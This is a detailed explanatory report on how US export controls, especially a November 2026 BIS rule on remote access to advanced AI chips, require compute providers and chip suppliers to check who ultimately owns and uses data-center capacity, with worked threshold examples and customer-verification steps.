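# Know-your-customer checks by AI compute providers, and their disclosure under chip export controls

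## Why renting AI chips raises a question that selling them does not

A firm runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the customer will do with the service. Banks have run these checks for decades, but compute providers, which rent out computing power on AI chips, have had no general US duty to do so. That changed in part on 19 November 2026. Since then, under a US rule, anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data center has been expected to find out what checks the data center makes on its customers.

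Compute providers include large clouds, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Both sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers, storage and networks over the internet without owning the hardware.

The rule mostly addresses concerns about China. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to Chinese companies buying abroad. A company now needs a license for these chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, a group the regulations call Country Group D:5. In this report, "restricted-country company" means any such firm.

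For several years, companies in restricted countries could apparently rent AI chips that they were not allowed to buy, though the US government now disputes that this was lawful. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips while data centers were built there to serve Chinese demand. Import figures cannot show how many of these chips were rented out. The article assumes that some were also sent on to China. This is diversion, which means moving chips to a buyer or country for which they were not authorized. Red-flag guidance from BIS, the US export control agency, lists both diversion and access to data centers among the ways Chinese operations seek advanced chips.

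### What an export license covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export license is permission from BIS to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. Most goods do not need a license. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and how the recipient will use it.

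The EAR still apply to a chip after it has left the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and passing it to a new holder inside one foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)". Either can require a U.S. license, even when no American company takes part.

An exporter that needs a license may still get one, depending on the destination and the recipient. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) summarized how BIS would treat applications under the October 2023 chip rules. BIS would presume denial for shipments to China, and presume approval for many other destinations unless the recipient was a company from a restricted country.

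These rules cover things that someone sends, so they fit renting badly. In October 2008 a company asked whether the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that providing computational capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

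Under the opinion, a provider that sent the customer controlled software or non-public technical manuals would still be exporting them. A provider that knew its service would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work, or missile work in certain countries, would need a license for the service itself. Treasury sanctions applied separately. An older rule barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using certain exported computers, even remotely. BIS decided that this rule did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

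A chip could leave the United States lawfully and stay in a foreign data center while a company that could not have bought it used it remotely. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) opens with a similar scenario. The November 2026 rule addresses this by making permission to ship the chip depend partly on who the data center's customers are. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep remote computing arrangements in third countries from defeating the existing restrictions.

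*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, treats this as a significant exception to the 2009 guidance. It adds that BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

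Selling and renting also differ in timing. A seller has to ask only once, before shipment, who will use a chip. A data center can serve a Malaysian bank in March and a Chinese firm's subsidiary in June on the same chips, without anything crossing a border, so it is harder for the exporter to know who uses a rented chip. Renting does have one advantage for regulators, which is central to the case made in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Nobody can recall a chip once it is sold, but a provider can cut off a tenant at any moment and already tracks how much each tenant uses.

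### One server and the companies around it

Take a single server holding eight Nvidia H100 chips. BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number it works on). An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

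1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The operation count treats a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips on a common scale, since a chip can generally do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, according to National Law Review, or about 2.3 times that of an H100. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so the eight in this server have an aggregate TPP of 126,656. TPP measures what a chip could do at full speed, so an idle H100 has the same TPP as a busy one. Recording actual use requires another measure, such as chip-hours.

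The server might pass through the following hands. The chain is invented, and in practice one company often fills several of these roles.

| Company | What it supplies | What it normally learns about the final user |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips, to a server maker | Little beyond the server maker's name, unless the order is for a known project |
| Server maker | The finished server, to a reseller | The reseller's name and perhaps the delivery address |
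| Hardware reseller | The server, to a neocloud abroad | Who is paying and where the server will stand |
| Data center operator | Floor space, power and cooling, to the neocloud | Its own tenant, the neocloud |
| Neocloud | Chip-hours, to a reseller of computing time | The account holder, its payments and its pattern of use |
| Reseller of computing time | A login, to the final user | The user's name, and its parent company if the reseller asks |
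| Final user | Perhaps a trained model, to someone else | Whom the work is really for |

The companies nearest the American end of the supply chain have the first duty to get an export license, but they know the least about the user. The reseller of computing time, which knows the most about the user, may never have handled a chip or heard from BIS.

Resellers of hardware and resellers of computing time can both hide the next customer in the chain. For hardware, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, guidance attached to the EAR, warns about orders from a distributor that could never be the end user, and mentions advanced computing items in particular. For computing time, Egan and Heim suggested that providers look into "sublessors", customers who rent capacity to rent it out again. The November 2026 rule also covers access that an intermediary provides to or for a restricted-country company,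 according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The word "for" matters in the last row of the table, where an acceptable customer may be training a model on someone else's behalf.

### What it means to "know"

Many license requirements in the EAR apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of some fact about the end use or end user. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the fact is true or will become true, so a long chain of resellers does not necessarily protect the companies in it. According to a BIS notice on the definition, such awareness can be inferred from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, traces the EAR's wording to 1996 and points to the same standard in US foreign bribery law, where it covers companies that pay bribes through agents. A supplier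 that strongly suspects a data center's main tenant is Chinese, and for that reason decides not to ask, is at serious risk of already having "knowledge" of that fact under the EAR.

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance gives exporters a procedure. An exporter looks for red flags, meaning signs of a possible violation, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. If it sees none, it may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If it sees one, it must inquire and then weigh all the information again. If doubt remains, it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a license application. BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

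Before the November 2026 rule, the guidance listed 29 red flags, and only one dealt with renting out computing power. That one concerned the customer exporting a finished AI model, not the customer's access to the chips.

### What KYC takes from banking

In export control, "know your customer" means that a company may trust a customer until something looks wrong, whereas in banking it means checking first. Egan and Heim used the banking version as their model for compute providers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and later amendments, US banks must identify each customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), assess the customer's risk, and examine riskier customers more closely. They must also keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

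Regulators did not enforce the system's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance with financial crime rules cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) proposed in April to "fundamentally reform" what the agency requires of financial institutions.

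Much of how banks check their customers also applies to computing. A compute provider can ask for incorporation papers and owners' names, which a corporate customer will usually have ready because its bank asked for them. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can monitor how much each customer uses without new equipment. As with structuring in banking, a customer could avoid scrutiny by splitting one large project across several accounts or providers.

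Compute providers can't monitor their customers as closely as banks can. A bank sees the amount and recipient of each payment, whereas a compute provider sees how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are networked, but usually not the code or the data. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see either. It is therefore hard to verify what a customer says it is doing, as Egan and Heim concede.

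Banks also have legal duties to verify their customers and report suspicious activity to the government. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify customers or share what they knew with the government. The article argues that such a duty would not amount to surveillance, since bank KYC does not. That comparison slightly understates what banks disclose, because suspicious activity reports describe particular customers' transactions. A compute provider's report would probably reveal less, because the provider has less information to report.

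### Who receives the information

After a provider checks its customers, it can disclose the results to its chip supplier, a government or the public. These disclosures serve different purposes and are easy to confuse.

The chip supplier needs information about the provider's customers to decide whether its shipment requires a license, and under the November 2026 rule it is expected to obtain enough to show that it lacked knowledge. But the supplier may also sell to the provider's competitors, so customer names are sensitive. A government can receive the names under legal protection and compare them across providers, which could expose a customer who splits its orders. Rival providers may struggle to make that comparison themselves because antitrust law can restrict what they share.

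The public would learn of the checks through a public KYC declaration, in which a provider states whom it checks, how, and with what results. None of the US measures listed below requires one. A provider can satisfy its supplier completely without publishing anything. If the supplier needs to know who owns the actual customers, even a well-written public policy will not be enough.

### US measures, 2021 to November 2026

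Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the chip controls as having expanded "in fits and starts". The main steps, including those on cloud customers, were these:

- **January 2021:** Executive Order 13984 tells the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US IaaS providers.
- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and to make its own.
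- **17 October 2023:** BIS releases rules, described by BIS as reinforcing those of 2022, that extend the chip controls to restricted-country companies worldwide.
- **October 2023:** Executive Order 14110 calls for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models on US clouds.
- **January 2024:** The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* sets out draft duties for US cloud providers and their foreign resellers.
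- **October 2024:** BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) creates a route for pre-approved data centers to receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- **16 January 2025:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds checks for the companies that manufacture and package chips.
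- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 2026:** BIS sets terms for licensing exports of Nvidia H200-class chips to China and Macau.
- **19 November 2026:** The remote access rule takes effect and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, along with the data center authorization of 2024, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

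## When a data center's customers trigger a license requirement

The rule of 19 November 2026 is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. The comment period runs for 60 days. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the deadline as 18 January 2027, while National Law Review gives it as 19 January, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday.

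The central provision for compute providers is section 744.24, a new part of the EAR. It requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS decides applications case by case, and the exceptions that let exporters ship some other controlled goods without applying are generally unavailable. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS says it is worried that these companies would use large volumes of rented compute to speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or upset military balances.

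### Which chips and which data centers

BIS sorts controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Section 744.24 applies to advanced AI chips (ECCN 3A090, except 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory), computers that contain them (4A090), and associated software and technology. It also applies to several entries ending in ".z", which cover equipment with comparable computing power that is on the control list mainly for another reason, such as encryption. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists all the codes.

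Building the server abroad does not avoid the requirement. Under the EAR's de minimis provisions, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled US content normally falls outside the regulations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that companies cannot use those provisions for a server with Nvidia chips if they know of the prohibited use.

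The license requirement applies only if the data center is outside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), written by the law firm Sheppard, infers this from the wording, since a chip in Texas has not been exported and a transfer (in-country) can only happen within a foreign country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Texas without triggering section 744.24, but renting 800 of the same chips in Norway would trigger it. The operator's nationality makes no difference, and WilmerHale points out that the section contains no exception for data centers abroad that US companies run.

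### How much hardware reaches the threshold

BIS did not convert the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review did so from manufacturers' performance figures:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
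| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer would need 758 of them to pass the 12,000,000 threshold, or 95 of the eight-chip servers described earlier. Each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so all 95 would draw up to roughly one megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, so the new threshold can apply to much smaller arrangements.

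The threshold applies to the access that restricted-country companies receive, regardless of the data center's size. An operator with 100,000 chips but no such customers provides no access that counts toward it. A customer that rents 758 H100s for a weekend counts the same as one that rents them for a year.

### Whose access counts

The relevant customers are companies from restricted countries, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. Law firms differ on the number of countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 members of Country Group D:5, to which the rule adds Macau, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries. A provider should therefore screen customers against the regulation itself. The rule treats Hong Kong as China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final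 Rule* (2026).

Access also counts if a data center provides it for a restricted-country company through an intermediary. In the preamble (the explanation published with the rule), BIS describes a customer from an unrestricted country that rents chips and then trains AI models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. In the rule, "Super Intelligence" refers to what most people call AI.

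Providing models is by far the broadest of these activities. Read literally, it could include a European firm that trains a model for its own use on rented chips and later licenses it to a retailer in Shanghai. It isn't clear that BIS intends to cover such cases. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to learn what customers do for their own clients, and that those customers may have to rewrite their contracts with those clients.

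Operators must also count across "linked data centers", which BIS defines as facilities whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be purely digital. Many clouds run their sites in roughly this way to let customers move work between them, so a large provider may have to treat a whole region as one data center. Two sites that share only a billing system would probably not be linked.

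### An example with two sites and three customers

Take an invented neocloud with 2,000 H100s at two linked sites, one in Norway and one in Finland. It has three customers:

| Customer | Chips in Norway | Chips in Finland | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian insurer, no foreign owners | 600 | 600 | 18,998,400 |
| Dutch game studio, ultimate parent in Shenzhen | 400 | 300 | 11,082,400 |
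| Singaporean contractor, training a model for a Beijing company | 100 | 0 | 1,583,200 |

When the neocloud orders more servers, its supplier has to decide whether to apply for a license. The insurer rents the most chips, but they don't count toward the license threshold. The studio is a restricted-country company because of its parent, so its 700 chips do count, and they total 917,600 TPP less than the threshold. The contractor has no Chinese owner, but it uses its chips on behalf of a Chinese company, so they count too.

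The supplier needs a license if the studio and the contractor are counted together, because their combined total is 12,665,600 TPP, but not if they are counted separately, because neither exceeds the threshold alone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly settle whether to combine separate restricted customers. The text refers to access for "companies", and the plural favors combining them. Katten, however, describes the threshold as applying to "a" restricted-country company and recommends tracking compute for each customer group. Until BIS clarifies this, combining them is safer, because a provider that wrongly counts them separately will have broken the rule.

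If the studio takes 58 more chips in Finland, it will have 758 in all, or 12,000,656 TPP, which is over the threshold even without counting the contractor. The studio would have 6,332,800 TPP in Norway and 5,667,856 in Finland. Neither site would reach the threshold by itself, so the license requirement depends on the link between them.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

The studio's chips might still not count if it used them only to suggest games to its players. Section 744.24 excludes compute that a data center provides solely for "commercial recommender systems", meaning tools that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content based on factors such as users' past behavior. Online shops and social media companies use these tools heavily, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the exclusion may help some that would otherwise come under the rule.

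The exclusion applies only if the customer designed the system exclusively for making recommendations and uses it only for that purpose. Any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software is ineligible, so a company that used the same cluster to rank videos and train a chatbot would lose the exclusion. The supplier must also send BIS information that, according to Katten, includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks made on that customer.

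Katten found that the preamble may contradict the exclusion from licensing. Under the preamble, operators that serve recommender systems can continue for 90 days and then need a license. A company planning to rely on the exclusion should first confirm with BIS that it is available.

### What the supplier has to find out

In the example, the supplier may not know that the studio has a parent in Shenzhen. Under BIS's older guidance, a supplier that saw no red flags could generally rely on what its customer told it. Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) changes this for data centers. A supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's KYC checks.

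That information must include whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. This question is wider than the license requirement, which depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, because Note 3 also covers owners who merely live in one of these places. The data center would have to include a Singaporean company whose controlling shareholder lives in Shanghai, even if that company had no parent company. Holland & Knight thinks the note may expand the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. National Law Review cites the preamble's explanation that BIS wants to stop companies from escaping through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

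If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes the supplier knows of the prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the red flag before it ships. The presumption applies whether the data center is hiding a Chinese customer or has never asked its customers who owns them. A neocloud with weak records could therefore lose access to new chips even if none of its customers is objectionable.

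How much information the supplier must obtain is less certain. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule as requiring suppliers to ask whether the data center's customers are restricted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts more weight on information about the data center's screening procedures. A copy of the provider's screening policy might meet the second reading but not the first, because it would not show the results of the screening. The words "whether any data center customers are subject to" such ownership favor Jones Day's reading, although they do not clearly require the names of all customers.

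### When the customers change after delivery

A supplier may ask the right questions, receive honest answers and ship chips lawfully to a data center. A month later, the data center may sign a large Chinese customer. BIS treats that change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer (in-country) that needs its own license, even though the chips stay in the same racks with the same operator.

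Whoever is now using or transferring the chips for that purpose must get this license. That will usually be the data center's operator, even if it had no part in the original export. In the example, the neocloud would need a license before giving the studio its 58 extra chips, and it might never have dealt with BIS before.

Suppliers have to warn recipients of this. Legal 500 places the duty in section 744.24(e), which applies when a supplier ships covered items without a license. According to Katten, the notice must be in writing and refer the recipient to BIS's KYC guidance. BIS can also tell particular companies that they need a license for specified items or destinations, which export lawyers call an "is informed" notice. A company that receives one can no longer argue that it lacked knowledge.

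National Law Review advises suppliers to keep checking for changes in how chips are used after delivery. This is sensible for a supplier that expects repeat orders, because what it learns about the chips already delivered will be relevant to the next shipment. The operator can hardly avoid monitoring, because it has to know each day how much compute its restricted-country customers can use and whether the next contract would put it over the limit.

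### Ninety days for existing customers

Some data centers were already renting large amounts of compute to restricted-country companies when BIS published the rule. Section 744.24(b)(3) gives them until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those without one face "future export restrictions".

A&O Shearman describes the 90 days as a window for applying, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the operator must have received the license by the deadline. An operator that applied in January could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own. According to *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, BIS has not said what happens to operators that apply but do not receive a license in time.

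The provision covers data centers that supply a "significant volume" of compute, a term BIS does not expressly define. A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to expect that the term includes anything over 12,000,000 TPP. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. Section 744.24 restricts sending chips and changing their use, and an operator that just keeps serving an existing customer does neither.

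Shipments in transit had a shorter grace period. Chips that were already on their way on 19 November, and hadn't previously needed a license, could still be delivered without one if they arrived within 30 days.

### The older rule and its 50 percent test

The 90 days may not help an operator whose main customer is a restricted-country company, because BIS says such an arrangement already needed a license. BIS bases this on section 744.23(a)(3), the October 2023 control on restricted-country companies abroad, which requires a license to supply advanced chips "for an entity" of that kind.

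Most companies seem to have read this as a rule about who received or bought the chips. In the 2026 preamble, BIS wrote that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to such recipients. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's interpretation that a supplier also ships chips "for" a restricted-country company if that company buys them, directly or through others, or is the data center's only or main remote user, with more than half of the total compute.

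This 50 percent test and the 12,000,000 TPP threshold can give different results, so a provider has to run both tests. In the example, the studio's 758 chips are over the threshold but make up only 38 percent of the neocloud's 2,000. If a small data center with 400 H100s rented 250 of them to a Chinese company, the customer would have access to 3,958,000 TPP, about a third of the threshold, but would use 62.5 percent of the data center's compute. Section 744.24 would not apply, but on BIS's reading section 744.23 would.

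BIS has told companies that violated the older requirement, as BIS now explains it, to report their possible violations through a voluntary self-disclosure. National Law Review objects that this makes the ban on renting retroactive. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and in 2025 BIS said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited the computing services companies could provide to China. Legal 500's alert on the remote access rule states that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing this kind of access.

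BIS can answer that "for" naturally includes acting on someone's behalf, and that a data center built mainly to serve one Chinese company is supplied "for" that company in the ordinary sense. This argument is strongest when the customer paid for the chips or reserved the whole site before they shipped. It is weaker when a customer happened to pass 50 percent, because that figure comes from the 2026 preamble and a company reading the 2023 text would not have found it.

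BIS also had a recent chance to make its reading known. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to this same group of companies, those with Chinese headquarters or parents, even outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the guidance as concerning companies that receive the chips. An operator accused of a violation in 2024 would have a good argument that it had no fair warning, but that argument is not available for violations from November 2026 onward. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything, which seems wise, since a disclosure might be taken as accepting BIS's interpretation.

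### Countries where the destination alone is enough

A supplier can need a license even if it finds that a data center has no restricted customers. The rule amends section 742.6 of the EAR to require a license for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. If the neocloud in the example were in Malaysia and served only the insurer, its supplier would still have to apply for a license.

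A supplier doesn't need this license if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, provided that someone files monthly reports with BIS. A US cloud company can therefore bring chips into its own Malaysian site while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license. This exclusion does not extend to section 744.24, so the US company must still check its customers.

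BIS reviews these applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. An individual data center has little influence over either. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also said it is pursuing penalties for countries and companies that evade the rule, which could include import restrictions or placement on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements.

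With these five, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* counts about 45 countries to which advanced chips need a license regardless of the customer, up from about 40. The United Arab Emirates has a separate, more favorable arrangement, which the US government set up in July 2026. Most shipments there need a license, but BIS presumes that it will grant one. The arrangement requires no license if the final recipient and all end users are on a list of companies that BIS has approved in advance. As in the other countries, the data center's customers can still trigger section 744.24.

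### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, instead required a license for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then exempted or favored particular countries, quantities and companies. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. Exports to the top tier were exempt from licensing, applications for the middle tier were likely to be approved, and applications for the bottom tier, which included China, were likely to be denied.

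Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the middle tier's presumption of approval applied only up to a cap for each country. An exception for small buyers covered up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large operators could apply for approval to build data centers around the world if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. BIS has now dropped that control.

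Poland was not on the AI Diffusion Rule's list of exempt allies. Under that rule, a Polish data center's chips would have needed a license once it passed the small-buyer limit, and would have counted toward Poland's cap, even if all its customers were Polish. Since November 2026, the same data center has generally been able to buy any number of chips without a license, as long as it doesn't give restricted-country companies more than 12,000,000 TPP or serve one of them as its main user.

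The new threshold is less than half the old small-buyer limit, but the old limit capped what a buyer could receive in a year, while the new one caps what certain customers of that buyer can use. The change probably helps most data centers in Europe. Those in the five listed countries gain less, because most of them still need a license, and any foreign operator with Chinese customers now has more to check. The AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to limit China's use of offshore data centers, according to Miller & Chevalier, but mainly by controlling how many chips went to each place. The November rule depends far more on operators knowing their customers, and on suppliers being able to find out what the operators know.

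### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS gets its authority over these exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exporting, reexporting and transferring items. For 17 years, BIS's published view was that providing computing capacity was a service and not any of these activities. The Act has not changed since then.

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would let BIS issue licenses and impose penalties for remote access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, S. 3519. The House bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

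This history is awkward for BIS because, on WilmerHale's reading, its support for the bill suggests that it thought it needed a change in the statute. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. They argued that existing controls restricted chip sales but did not adequately deal with remote access, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. BIS's announcement also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale thinks suggests disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

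Still, the requirement that suppliers look at a data center's customers before shipping would probably be the hardest part of the rule to overturn, because it resembles conditions BIS already places on export licenses. A supplier that ships a chip is exporting an item, and BIS has long made export licenses depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. BIS applied this power to compute in a January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, which required applicants for licenses to send H200-class chips to China to list remote end users connected with China or seven other places.

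BIS's treatment of later changes in use is more open to challenge. It has a basis in the text of the EAR, which define a transfer (in-country) to include a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country. But a data center that signs a new tenant would argue that its end use is still renting out computing power and that only the customer has changed. If a court agreed, BIS could still refuse new chips to that data center but would have trouble penalizing it for how it used the old ones.

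BIS's position is weakest where a data center had chips and customers in place before the rule and has changed nothing since. Requiring it to get a license to continue looks very much like regulating the service itself, which is what the Remote Access Security Act would authorize. This offers only a little reassurance to a provider deciding what to do before 17 February, because even an operator that won in court would eventually need more chips, and its supplier would still have to ask who its customers were.

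## Identifying the customer and the owners behind it

A data center has to identify its customers' owners before it can report them to its chip supplier. Two documents that predate the November 2026 rule help with this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dated 13 May, for companies that sell chips and servers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for US cloud providers has not become law, but it is the most detailed official design for checking cloud customers. Its text appears in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

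Neither document was enough on its own even before November. Combining them, and adding what the new rule requires, gives a check with seven steps:

| Step | What to get | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Business license or registration extract | The company exists, and since when | Who runs it |
| Address and line of business | Street address, website, description of the business | Whether the company plausibly needs this much compute | Where the actual users are |
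| Ultimate parent | Signed chart of every company up to the top, with headquarters | Whether this is a restricted-country company | Whether the chart is complete |
| Beneficial owners | Shareholder registers and agreements, identity documents | Who owns or controls the company on paper | People holding shares for someone else |
| US lists | Nothing from the customer; the provider searches the names | Whether any known name is on a list | Unlisted companies that listed ones own |
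| Stated use | Signed statement of what the compute is for | A promise that the provider can enforce | Whether the promise is true |
| Work for others | Signed statement on resale and on models for clients, with names | Whose access may count toward the threshold | The clients' own clients |

### Confirming that the company is real

BIS recommends that suppliers get a copy of each new customer's business license and check when the customer was incorporated. It gives incorporation after October 2022, when the chip controls began, as an example of what to look for, presumably because a company set up to get around the controls would have been founded after they began. Many ordinary AI start-ups were also founded after that date, so the date means little by itself. It means more if the company also has almost no online presence, or if the English and non-English versions of its website differ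 in suspicious ways, both of which BIS lists as red flags.

Several of BIS's red flags concern addresses. A customer might give a home address when ordering far more chips than one person could use, or give the address of a law office, virtual office or shipping company. It might also share an address with a company on a US government list. These signs are less useful for renting out computing power than for selling chips, because cloud customers don't receive deliveries and small software firms often use virtual offices.

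A provider can learn more from where its customer logs in. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to record where each foreign customer would use the service, the IP addresses used to reach the account, and the date and time of each access. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection and usually indicates its rough location. A customer can disguise its location, so logins from Singapore are weak evidence that it is there. But if the administrators of a supposedly Norwegian company log in from Shenzhen every day, the provider should ask for an explanation.

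The proposal also required the customer's name and any other names it had used, its main place of business, the country under whose laws it was organized, its beneficial owners, an email address, a telephone number, and its means and source of payment. Payment details could include a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet. These details are worth collecting because a company that pays for someone else's computing may be the one that wants the work done.

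Commerce was mainly worried about foreign hackers using US servers, and its list did not include the headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent. This is a serious gap for export controls, because a provider could have collected everything on the list and still been unable to tell a supplier whether the customer was a restricted-country company.

### Finding the parent and the owners

A provider needs to identify both the customer's ultimate parent, which is a company, and its beneficial owners, who are people and may live in a different country.

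In its 2025 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated it as a red flag if a customer refused to say where it or its parent company was headquartered, or answered incompletely. An ownership chart signed by the customer is a reasonable start, but the provider should check it against official records where it can.

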